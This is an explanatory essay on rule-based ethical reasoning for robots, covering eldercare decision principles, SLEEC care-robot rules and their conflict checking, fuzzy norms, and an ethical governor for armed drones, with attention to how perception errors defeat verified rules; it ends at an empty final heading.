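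The later eldercare robot has to do more of this itself. It reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, including "low battery", "refused medication" and "no interaction". A decision tree, which the program learned from examples supplied by the project's ethicist, converts these into scores, so one mistaken perception can alter the scores of several actions at once. In another situation from *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), reminding the patient scores 1 on honouring commitments and is the best action, but after the refusal in the table above, it scores −1 on that duty. A robot that misses a spoken refusal could therefore easily keep reminding the patient.

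The principle has no term for uncertainty about the scores, so a harm score of 1 has the same effect whether the robot is certain or guessing. Anderson and Anderson call time and probability "meta-features", which affect the scores but may not belong in the principle, and leave them to other parts of the system.

Liao and colleagues accept that perceptions are often unreliable, and propose checking them for contradictions. For example, a robot perceives that its battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. A rule lets "fully charged" override "low battery" only if the battery is normal, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. This check helps when perceptions conflict, but a misheard "yes" from a patient may not contradict any other perception.

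*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the method running on both a simulated and a real robot, and the group reported that the decision procedure could run about ten times a second. That is fast enough for a care home, and it answers ETHICAA's worry about slow ethical reasoning, at least for a robot with six actions. Perception is the weaker part. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reviews GenEth alongside several other ethical reasoning systems and finds that the case studies either gathered evidence in very simple ways or relied on an "oracle" to supply information in a suitable form.

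### The test with five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test" to evaluate the principles, named after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. They put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists and compared the answers with the system's. The questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and a car that may take control from its driver. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88 per cent) matched the system's.

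At most two of the five ethicists disagreed with the system on any of the 28 questions, and all five agreed with it on 17. Disagreement was greatest over refused treatment, where the Andersons think machines are less likely to be used because the decisions are so sensitive.

This figure makes the system look better than it should, for two reasons. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles, so they tested only whether other ethicists shared the original verdicts. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the score is 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent, and the lowest individual score among the other four is 75 per cent. Even that is well above the roughly 50 per cent expected by chance, since each GenEth dilemma has two options.

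The test also left out situation assessment. The questions described each situation in words, so no robot had to work out from its sensors whether a patient was refusing or how much harm would follow. The Andersons expect that agreement would rise if the questions made the ethical features more explicit. They are probably right, but such questions would leave out even more of the interpretation that a robot has to do.

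### What a list of scores leaves out

Generalising from cases means discarding most of their details. If one patient refuses a pill because it made them sick yesterday and another refuses out of confusion, the two refusals may get the same scores, and the robot must then treat them the same way.

The driving principle shows how this can go wrong. GenEth learned it from six cases. In one of them, a person is in front of the car and the driver cannot change lanes. Under the principle, a one-point advantage in either staying in lane or preventing imminent harm to people is enough on its own to make an option preferable. If the next lane is instead clear and the driver is about to hit the person, taking control and swerving does better on preventing harm, while leaving the driver in control does better on staying in lane. Each option is then preferable to the other, so the principle cannot be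 used to choose between them, even though hardly anyone would find the choice difficult.

The Andersons acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything an assisted-driving system should do, and reply that more cases will refine the principle. That would work here. Once an ethicist adds the swerving case and says the car should take control, GenEth has to tighten the lane clause, perhaps by requiring that staying in lane does not put people in much greater danger. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* traces the method to John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who proposed generalising from intuitions about cases, testing the result on further cases and repeating the process.

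But GenEth finds a contradiction only when an ethicist has judged both cases, so a robot that meets an unforeseen case will apply the principle it already has. Repairing the principle can also require the robot to perceive more. When the Andersons added a case in which the patient does not respond to the reminder at all, they needed a new feature, interaction, and a robot using it has to distinguish silence from refusal. Philosophers disagree about whether any list of features could be complete, but even a complete list would help only a robot that could score every feature on it.

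Hooker and Kim object to the ethicists' verdicts themselves. They argue that moral intuitions vary with irrelevant circumstances, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence for the second point is indirect because the review they cite, as they say in a footnote, compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour.

The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is itself a choice. This seems right for the reminder robot, which will either call someone or not. The Andersons' restriction works only if designers can keep the robot out of disputed situations in advance.

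Their other objection concerns how many people an action affects. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. To forbid this, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This would be a serious problem if GenEth added up its scores, but it doesn't, and a clause can let one duty prevail whatever the score on another. However, the learned principles have no feature for the number of people affected, so an ethicist would have to notice the gap and add one.

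### Reasons and priorities instead of scores

Some recent projects have language models draft a robot's rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, still uses feedback on particular cases but replaces the scores with reasons. It adds these reasons to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

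In the thesis's example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge sometimes fall into the water, where they soon drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can also knock people in by colliding with them. If it is rewarded only for deliveries, it has no incentive to rescue people or to avoid knocking them in.

Dargasz therefore adds a reasoning unit that contains *default rules*, which hold unless something overrides them. The format comes from the philosopher John Horty. One rule obliges the robot to rescue anyone in the water, and another obliges it not to push anyone off the bridge. If the robot cannot meet both obligations, a priority order determines which rule prevails.

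The robot learns the rules and their order from a "moral judge", which might be a group of people with a stake in the system. If the robot passes a drowning person without helping, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the missing rule. Separate modules then turn obligations into behaviour. A rescue is a task that the robot can learn by practice, while the ban on pushing people is a constraint that can block certain moves.

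Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, with a rule-based program as the judge. The agent learned its reasons from the program's feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred from them. Dargasz also compared the prototype with a popular alternative that builds ethical goals into the rewards. Dargasz considers the results promising but reports limitations in both the architecture and the prototype. The experiments show that learned reasons can redirect a learned behaviour in a small artificial world. Because the judge was a program, they do not test what happens when human judges disagree.

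The reasons are cruder than GenEth's scores. A person is either in the water or not, so no score can be off by a point. But a strong swimmer and a drowning child count the same unless the designers give them separate conditions. The thesis itself discusses how the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

The priority order also depends entirely on the judge. According to Dargasz, an agent that has learned to put rescue first and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is arguably reasoning soundly. The principle of nonmaleficence, as Hutler and colleagues define it, would forbid the push. The architecture can learn either order, but either way the robot would still have to recognise that the person in the river needs help.

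## Rules with exceptions: care robots and the person on the floor

The rules in Dargasz's bridge world hold unless something overrides them. Researchers at the University of York and their partners write rules of this kind by hand for care robots, and work out the exceptions with the people the robot will affect. They call these *SLEEC rules*, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them.

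### From a principle to an "unless" clause

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, work through the method with a robot that helps people dress at home. They start from a broad, unranked list of principles that includes Ross's duties. A philosopher who thinks all these duties derive from a single one, such as doing good, can still accept every duty on the list, so the team can begin without settling which ethical theory is right.

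A robot cannot sense autonomy or privacy, so the team looks for a *proxy* that it can register instead. Giving instructions is a proxy for autonomy, for example, because a person who gives the orders keeps some control. Roboticists list what the robot can do, and the team matches each proxy to a capability. The team can write a preliminary rule only if the robot has a suitable capability. Lawyers, carers, users and others then look for principles that the rule might violate, and add an exception clause for any they find.

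| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Principle | respect for autonomy |
| Stand-in | the user's instructions |
| Capabilities | voice recognition, control of the curtains |
| Preliminary rule | open the curtains when the user asks |
| Exception for privacy | unless the user is undressed; then keep them closed and explain why |
| Exception for distress | unless the user is highly distressed; then open them |

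The group added the exception for distress last. They realised that a robot that refuses to open the curtains may badly upset its user, and decided that this harm outweighs the loss of privacy.

Each of these exceptions gives the robot more to recognise. The preliminary rule only requires it to understand a spoken request. With both exceptions, it also has to judge whether the user is undressed and how distressed they are. Sensing distress brings another duty, because Townsend and colleagues add a rule that the robot must tell users if it is reading their emotions. Some exceptions don't require the robot to recognise anything more. For example, another of the team's rules has the robot close the curtains before dressing someone unless the room is on the third floor or higher, and an installer could enter the floor number.

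Townsend and colleagues do not expect to find every exception, and they quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules could cover every conceivable circumstance. They stop refining a rule when further changes no longer add confidence in it. They accept that the people they consult may never agree about some conflicts.

### A robot that can call for help

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages that lead from principles to a finished robot. Its example is the prototype home robot of the ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction). The robot is mobile, has an arm, and supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two tasks for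 the robot, helping to cook a simple pasta dish and calling emergency support after a fall or in a fire.

In the first stage, the developers list the robot's capabilities. *Events* are things that happen at a particular moment, such as a smoke alarm, the detection of a person on the floor or a call to emergency support. *Measures* are values that the robot reads when needed, such as whether the user is busy or assents to a call.

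In the second stage, the developers and the people they consult write the rules, for which Calinescu and colleagues recommend Townsend's method. The paper gives three:

| Rule | When | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | it is time for a meal | tell the user within 10 minutes | the user is busy; then remind them later |
| R2 | the smoke detector sounds | call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
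| R3 | a person is on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | the person does not assent; then do not call within 4 minutes |

The team writes these rules in a small formal language that is close to English. R2, for instance, reads "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes".

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the time limits exactly. If the trigger occurs at time s and the limit is t, the robot satisfies "call within t" by calling at least once from s to s + t, inclusive. It satisfies "do not call within t" by making no call in that interval. After the interval, the rule no longer applies. So if a person on the floor does not assent, R3 forbids a call for four minutes and afterwards neither requires nor forbids one.

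### A fall and a smoke alarm

The third stage is to check the rules against one another before anyone builds them into the robot. This check reveals a conflict between R2 and R3. The paper gives the length of R3's ban on calling as three minutes in its text and four in its table. Suppose a person falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone. By the table's figure, R3 forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke detector sounds at 12:01, R2 requires a call by 12:03, so the robot has to break one of the rules.

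This happens whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time, but waiting is unwise in a fire.

Feng and colleagues call this a *situational conflict*. The robot has broken no rule so far, but whatever it does next will break one. In a *vacuous conflict*, the robot cannot obey the rules in any situation that triggers one of them. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, while another forbids it to open them until 40 minutes have passed.

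Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening R3's ban to one minute. After a fall at noon, the ban ends at 12:01, and any later smoke alarm leaves the robot at least a minute to call.

The repair works if the fall comes first. By Feng and colleagues' definitions, the rules can still conflict if the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds at noon, giving the robot two minutes to call, and it has not yet called when the person falls at 12:01:30 and refuses help. R2 requires a call by 12:02:00, but the shortened ban lasts until 12:02:30. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this, but R2 does not require it to.

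Such clashes are easy to miss when reading a list of rules, so the researchers have built tools to find them. One tool translates the rules into a process model and compares them in pairs. Feng and colleagues' tool translates the whole set into logic, and a solver looks for sequences of events that satisfy or break the rules. In nine case studies, ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others used it on 233 rules and found 62 problems. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a version with an editor where people without technical training can write rules, choose which checks to run and get a readable diagnosis.

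### The person who cannot answer

Rules can also fail without conflicting with each other. R3 forbids a call without the person's assent, which an unconscious person cannot give, so it rules out a call for the person who most needs one. Calinescu and colleagues write that the robot then has no way to call for an unresponsive person. Strictly speaking, the ban ends after four minutes, but R3 does not require a call after that either.

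A test for *over-restrictiveness* exposes this fault. The rule writers describe something the robot must be able to do, and the solver searches for a sequence of events in which the robot does it without breaking a rule. If there is none, the rules are too strict. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot has to call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never stay with the person for half an hour. In a test for *insufficiency*, the writers describe something that must not happen, and the solver searches for a way it could happen while the robot obeys every rule.

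Both tests depend on which situations the writers anticipate. The solver can find the fault in R3 only if somebody has thought of an unresponsive person and listed helping them as one of the robot's purposes.

The repaired rule, R3′, uses a new measure of whether the user is responsive. The robot must call within four minutes unless the user is responsive and does not assent, in which case it must not call for one minute.

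| Person on the floor | Original rule R3 | Repaired rule R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| awake and assents | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| awake and refuses | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| awake but gives no clear answer | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| unresponsive | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |

The robot now needs a new ability. Calinescu and colleagues suggest it could ask "Are you okay?" and use a deep-learning system to check for a response.

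The repair also weakens the right of people who are awake to refuse a call. The team shortened the ban on calling because of smoke alarms, but the shorter ban applies to every fall, so after one minute R3′ allows the robot to call even if the person has clearly refused. Giving R2 priority over R3 would have removed the clash without weakening that right, and the team does give smoke alarms priority when it describes how to build the robot.

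Applying R3's exception only when the person refuses could also solve the unconscious person's problem. The measure for assent has only two values, so it treats a person who says "no" the same as one who says nothing. The Andersons had the same difficulty with medication reminders and had to add a feature to distinguish silence from refusal. With the narrower exception, the robot would make the call for someone who was unconscious, or awake but too confused to answer, without testing responsiveness. It would still have to recognise a refusal, but that is probably easier than recognising unconsciousness.

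The timing of the robot's readings is another problem. In Feng and colleagues' logic, a rule's conditions keep the values they had when the trigger occurred. If someone refuses help and passes out a minute later, the refusal therefore still holds, and R3′ requires no call unless the robot registers a new fall. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes measures as supplying their information immediately, but a robot has to ask a question and wait before it knows whether anyone will answer. Calinescu and colleagues list a related open challenge. Consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot's sensors update several times a second, so somebody has to decide how often the robot should recheck each condition.

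### From checked rules to a verified design

In the fourth stage, the developers build the rules into the robot. They label situations in its training data as following or breaking the rules, and they add guardrails, which are separate programs that monitor what the robot perceives and block forbidden actions.

A rule's meaning can change during this step. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for R3′ as blocking the call unless the person assents, with an exception for smoke alarms. That is the condition from the original R3, so a robot built to this description would again fail to call for an unconscious person. The error is probably just a slip in a short summary, but a programmer could make the same one in the code.

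In the fifth stage, verification, engineers model the robot's control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a program searches the model for behaviour that breaks a rule. In the ALMI example, the designers have let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The program produces a sequence of events in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes more than four minutes to call, so the designers have to change the model.

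This kind of proof covers what the robot does with its readings but not whether the readings are right. As Calinescu and colleagues explain, the rules do not prescribe how a robot learns about its surroundings. Developers might use a camera, a smartwatch or a pressure mat to detect a fall, and the proof would be the same for all three.

Calinescu and colleagues say developers should cancel the robot if they cannot complete a stage, even after going back to earlier ones. They consider this a good outcome because it keeps a machine that might violate people's norms out of use. A project may reach that point if the robot needs a new sensing ability that turns out to be too expensive or not to exist.

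### Missed calls from a robot that obeys its rules

A made-up example shows that serious errors can remain after verification. Suppose the robot misses 5 per cent of falls and judges 10 per cent of the unresponsive people it does detect to be responsive. Of 1,000 people who fall and lose consciousness, it misses 50. It detects the other 950 but judges 95 of them responsive. Those 95 do not assent, so the exception in R3′ applies to them. Altogether, 145 people, or 14.5 per cent, get no required call.

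In general, if m is the share of falls the robot misses and r is the share of detected unresponsive people it misjudges, the share of required calls it fails to make is m + (1 − m) × r. In each of these cases, the robot applied every rule correctly to the description it had.

Under the original R3, even a robot with perfect perception would have had no duty to call for any of the 1,000. Most of the harm in this example therefore comes from a badly written rule, and the rule writers could remove that harm by rewriting it. The remaining 14.5 per cent comes from errors in situation assessment, and rewording "responsive" will not fix the missed falls.

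Asking again might help. If the two mistakes were independent, the robot would misjudge only 1 per cent of the unresponsive people it detected, and the total would fall to about 6 per cent. But speech from a television could cause the same mistake both times.

Developers could also make the robot treat every unclear sound as no response. It would then call for help more often when the person is unconscious, but also when the person is awake and does not want a call. As with the diabetic patient's monitor, the threshold for calling depends on how much worse a missed call is than an unwanted one. R3′ does not set this threshold, so an engineer will have to set it in the response detector, perhaps without consulting the carers and lawyers who helped write the rule.

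### Nine rules and 750 simulated situations

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is running. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, a model of the rules determines what the robot must do, and an executor converts the result into tasks that override the robot's other plans. The rules are separate from the robot's program, so developers can change them without rewriting the program.

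The example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. Nine rules cover exercise sessions, meals, snacks and requests for patients' data. Some conditions are easy to measure, such as whether a room is too warm (26 degrees Celsius or above), but others are much harder, such as whether a patient is "particularly distressed" or has hurt themselves while exercising.

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases by giving the conditions random values, and worked out in advance what the rules required in each. The software gave the right answer in all 750. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds and the longest was 104. In further tests with artificial sets of rules, doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the rule model's running time, but a set as small as this one needs only a few milliseconds.

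The software had no failures in 750 random cases, which is good evidence that it applies these nine rules as intended. Its true failure rate for cases drawn the same way is probably below 0.4 per cent. The delay is also short enough for a care robot, even when it has to call for help in an emergency.

However, the team simulated the robot's perception. The software received "the user has physical issues" as a ready-made value, so no robot had to tell an injured patient from a resting one. The 76.1 milliseconds run from the simulated condition until the robot receives its instruction, so they exclude the time needed to recognise a fall or wait for an answer. The team also demonstrated one of the nine rules on a real humanoid robot, ARI, which showed a patient the next exercise and asked how they wanted to continue. That prototype did not yet implement the rules' time limits.

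Nor does a perfect score mean that the rules are good. The rule demonstrated on ARI concerns a patient who has stopped exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen what they would like to do.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

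In De Sanctis and colleagues' formula, an exception applies only if the conditions of all the earlier exceptions also hold. Suppose a patient completes every repetition but hurts a knee. The condition about too few repetitions is false, so the software never reaches the condition about injuries, and the robot shows the next exercise. This would count as correct in the 750 tests. The team argues that this order avoids needless interruptions, and it leaves severe physical problems to the robot's main program.

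In Calinescu and colleagues' language, by contrast, the last exception whose condition is true prevails, whether or not the earlier conditions are true. A robot that followed this convention would suspend the session and alert the nurse. The same English sentence can therefore lead to opposite actions, depending on how the programmers interpret "unless".

Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules and improved several. They disagreed about the basis for a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement. The team changed the rule's label, but the robot would withhold the data in either case. This counts somewhat against ETHICAA's worry that designers have no agreed ground for preferring one principle to another, because people can sometimes agree on a rule without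 agreeing on the principle behind it. But all four reviewers worked in computing-related fields, and nurses or patients might have raised different objections.

De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not cover every ethically relevant situation. Their claim that the software keeps the robot's behaviour ethical depends on the rules being complete. None of the nine rules covers a patient who faints during a meal, so the software would do nothing, even if the robot saw clearly what had happened.

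### An older habit of supplying the facts

Dennis and Fisher found in their 2018 survey of GenEth and similar systems that researchers had often tested ethical software on ready-made descriptions of situations. ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft, received possible flight plans labelled with any collisions or breaches of the rules of the air they would involve, and chose the least bad one. An "ethical governor" for armed robots assumed that the robot could recognise its targets accurately.

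Supplying the facts in a test lets developers check a robot's reasoning separately from its perception. If a robot behaves badly in a full trial, they may not know whether it misread the situation or reasoned badly about it. Dennis and Fisher recommend building the same separation into the robot. In their design, several modules each gather evidence about one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and an "arbiter" makes the decision. Developers could then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

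SLEEC@run.time has a similar structure, and its tests cover the part that corresponds to the arbiter. Dennis and Fisher called evidence gathering particularly under-explored, and the largest test of SLEEC@run.time, eight years later, did not include it.

### Conditions that are true to a degree

Part of the difficulty is that words such as "undressed" and "distressed" have no sharp boundary. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose handling this with *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. They apply it to Townsend and colleagues' rule about the curtains.

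To define "dressed", the user gives each type of clothing a value and sets a threshold for the total. In the example, a dress counts as 1, nightwear as 0.8, trousers or a skirt as 0.5, a top as 0.4, and socks or a hat as 0.1. A second pair of socks adds nothing. The threshold is 0.8, so a user in a T-shirt and trousers (0.9) counts as dressed, and a user in trousers and a hat (0.6) counts as undressed.

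The score for "distressed" depends on age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. The program works out how far each reading belongs to categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". Three categories for each of four readings make 81 combinations, and a table assigns each combination i a distress value Dᵢ of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). The weight of a combination, wᵢ, is the smallest of its four degrees of membership. The distress score is then the weighted average:

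D = (sum of wᵢ × Dᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

If the user is undressed, the robot opens the curtains only if D is above 0.6. In the paper's example, D is 0.635, so the robot opens them.

This last step turns the degrees back into a yes or a no, and the result depends on where the designers set the cut-off. If only medium and high distress contribute to the average, a score of 0.635 means a weight of 55 per cent on medium and 45 per cent on high. The robot treats the user as highly distressed even though medium has the greater weight. With a cut-off of 0.65, halfway between the values for medium and high, it would have kept the curtains closed.

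The choice of evidence matters even more than the cut-off. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi class a heart rate of 90 to 153 beats a minute as medium, and one above 180 as high. The medium range is exactly what trainers commonly recommend for exercise, 50 to 85 per cent of the usual estimate of maximum heart rate, which is 180 at that age. Someone sitting still with a pulse of 150 is probably unwell or very frightened, but this scale would class their heart rate as medium. A high pulse, temperature and blood pressure could come from illness rather than anger about the curtains.

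Assadi and Inverardi have so far only illustrated the method with a worked example, and have not tried it on a robot or with patients. Its best feature is that users can decide what counts as being dressed. That helps with what a condition means, but much less with mistakes about whether it holds. A degree of 0.635 describes how distressed the user is, not how likely the robot is to be right, so a designer cannot compare it with the probability threshold for calling.

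Fuzzy logic could represent a groan or a flicker of the eyelids from the person on the floor as a partial response, and the robot could call unless the response was clear. But if the microphone picks up a voice from the television and the robot mistakes it for the user's, the degree of responsiveness will be close to 1, and R3′ will not require a call.

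## Telling combatants from civilians: the ethical governor for armed robots

Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey included an "ethical governor" for armed robots. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed it with colleagues, using funding from the US Army Research Office. The governor checks each attack that a robot's control system proposes and blocks any that would break the law of war.

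A rule-following machine seems well suited to war, because states have already written down much of what soldiers may and may not do. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner give this as their reason for using fairly simple logic. They think healthcare would need richer logic because its rules are less explicit.

### Distinction and proportionality

The principle of *distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. The principle of *proportionality* applies when an attack on a lawful target would also harm civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids such an attack if the expected harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts both principles.

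The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about their status. It sets no probability threshold for doubt, so a robot's designer has to choose one.

### How the governor decides

Arkin's team named the governor after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the robot's control system and its weapons, and handles each proposed attack in several steps:

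1. *Gather evidence.* The governor turns sensor data, mission orders and outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is in the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. *Check the target's identity.* The robot must be certain enough that the target is an enemy, by a threshold that people set before the mission. If it is not, it holds fire and can move to get a better view.
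3. *Check the prohibitions.* These come from the law of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. If any of them applies, the governor vetoes the attack.
4. *Check the obligations.* The rules of engagement may state, for example, that the robot must attack enemy convoys. If no obligation applies, the governor vetoes the attack even though nothing forbids it.
5. *Estimate collateral damage.* The governor searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that keeps civilian harm within the level allowed for that target. If it finds none, it vetoes the attack.

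After a veto, the governor reports the rule responsible to the robot's planning software and the human commander. The search in the last step follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's stricter version of double effect, which requires attackers not to intend civilian deaths and also to try to reduce them.

Missing evidence can prevent an attack at one step and allow it at another. If the robot cannot establish that the target is an enemy, it does not fire. But if it fails to notice a hospital, the governor receives no statement about one and does not apply the ban on attacking nearby. The same is true of anything else the veto is meant to protect.

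### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. A simulated drone patrols a set route, and its control system proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies.

In one scenario, based loosely on a real event, the drone detects enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The control system orders an attack. The governor blocks it under a rule against attacking near cultural landmarks, which include cemeteries, and reports the reason.

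The rule protects the cemetery rather than the funeral, so it would not have applied if the same soldiers had been carrying the coffin along an ordinary road. A cemetery is also one of the easiest things for a robot to recognise, because a map shows where it is.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy has a hospital to its west, an apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement require an attack. The governor finds a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It permits the strike because the convoy is important enough to allow limited civilian harm.

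The drone carried missiles as well as the bomb. In the prototype's made-up figures, the missiles could harm civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, but were also much less likely to stop the convoy (20 per cent against 90). The algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and moves to a weaker one only if the harm would exceed the allowed level, so it never checked whether a missile might have spared the taxi. Protocol I requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons to minimise civilian harm. A lawyer could find this flaw by reading the algorithm, and a programmer could fix it without improving the robot's sensors.

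As in the tests of SLEEC@run.time, the simulation supplied the facts, so the governor did not have to identify the soldiers itself. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume accurate target discrimination is achievable, and that it is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

### Who counts as a combatant

"Combatant" here means anyone the law allows an attacker to target directly. A uniform identifies many of them, but the law protects some people who wear one and permits attacks on some who don't.

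Soldiers who clearly show they want to surrender are protected from attack, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. They might still have rifles slung over their shoulders. Soldiers who are unconscious, or too badly wounded to defend themselves, are also protected, but from the air a man lying still in a ditch could be unconscious, hiding or taking aim. Army medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients without losing their protection.

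Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people and property, the harm must follow directly from the act, and the purpose must be to support one side against the other. By this test, someone who drives ammunition to a firing position is taking a direct part, but a worker who packs it in a factory is not. The ICRC holds that a farmer who plants a bomb one night and goes back to the fields is protected again the next day, unless fighting is the farmer's regular role in an armed group. Some governments and lawyers dispute this.

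Many civilians carry guns for reasons unrelated to the war. A shepherd may need a rifle against thieves, and a shop may employ an armed guard. A robot that treated anyone with a gun as a combatant would misclassify both the shepherd and the guard, even if it recognised guns perfectly.

If a target the governor has already identified surrenders or is wounded, the governor reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take them prisoner. The robot must first recognise the surrender or the wound, but the governor contains no method for doing so.

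### Nineteen combatants among 68 suspects

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when combatants are rare. Suppose a robot observes a village of 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants. Its classifier recognises 95 per cent of combatants (its *sensitivity*) and mistakes 5 per cent of civilians for combatants (its false-positive rate).

It correctly labels 19 of the 20 combatants, but it also labels 49 of the 980 civilians (5 per cent) as combatants. Of the 68 people it labels as combatants, only 19 (28 per cent) are combatants.

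In general, if s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the share of combatants in the population (the *base rate*), then the share of labelled people who really are combatants is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

| False-positive rate | Combatants labelled | Civilians labelled | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 1% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 19 | about 1 | 95% |

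Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 per cent removes four-fifths of the mistakes, but a third of the people labelled as combatants are still civilians. For 95 per cent of the people it labels as combatants in this village to be combatants, the classifier can mistake only about one civilian in 1,000 for a combatant.

On a battlefield where 900 of the 1,000 people are combatants, the original classifier would correctly label 855 of them as combatants and mislabel 5 civilians as combatants, so more than 99 per cent of its "combatant" labels would be right. A test result from one place may therefore be of little use in predicting how the same machine will perform in another.

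Suppose engineers test the classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, and 95 per cent of the people it labels as combatants are combatants. The engineers therefore have it report 95 per cent certainty with each such label. A governor with a certainty threshold of 90 per cent would then accept all 68 villagers as properly identified combatants. Later steps might stop some of the attacks for other reasons, such as a nearby clinic, but none of them checks whether the shepherd is a fighter.

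The engineers could correct the reported certainty if they knew the base rate of combatants in the village, but in a conflict among civilians they often have to guess it. Requiring two independent positive results would leave about 18 combatants and 2 civilians flagged, but a second look at the shepherd would not be independent of the first, because he would still have his rifle.

### The value of the target

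Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, distinguishes an "easy" proportionality problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is to limit the damage from an attack by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming point. The hard problem is to decide whether the military advantage justifies the expected civilian harm at all.

Searching through weapons and release positions is the easy part of the governor's task. Deciding how much collateral damage to permit is harder, and the prototype uses a table for this. People rate the target's military importance from 1 to 5. The governor permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. These values were only examples, and someone would have to decide how many deaths count as "low".

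A robot can perceive a truck but cannot perceive how important it is as a target. An ammunition truck matters more just before an offensive than after a ceasefire, although it looks the same. Commanders can rate its importance before the mission, but the rating may be out of date by the time the robot finds the truck. Onera's formal model of a drone needed the same kind of outside judgement.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous weapon could work out such weights for itself. Before deciding whether to fire, it would simulate scenarios with different levels of proportionality and of protection for its own side's forces, and derive the weights from them. The weights would depend on the choice of scenarios, so whoever designed the simulation would be making much of the moral judgement.

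### Could a robot do better than a soldier?

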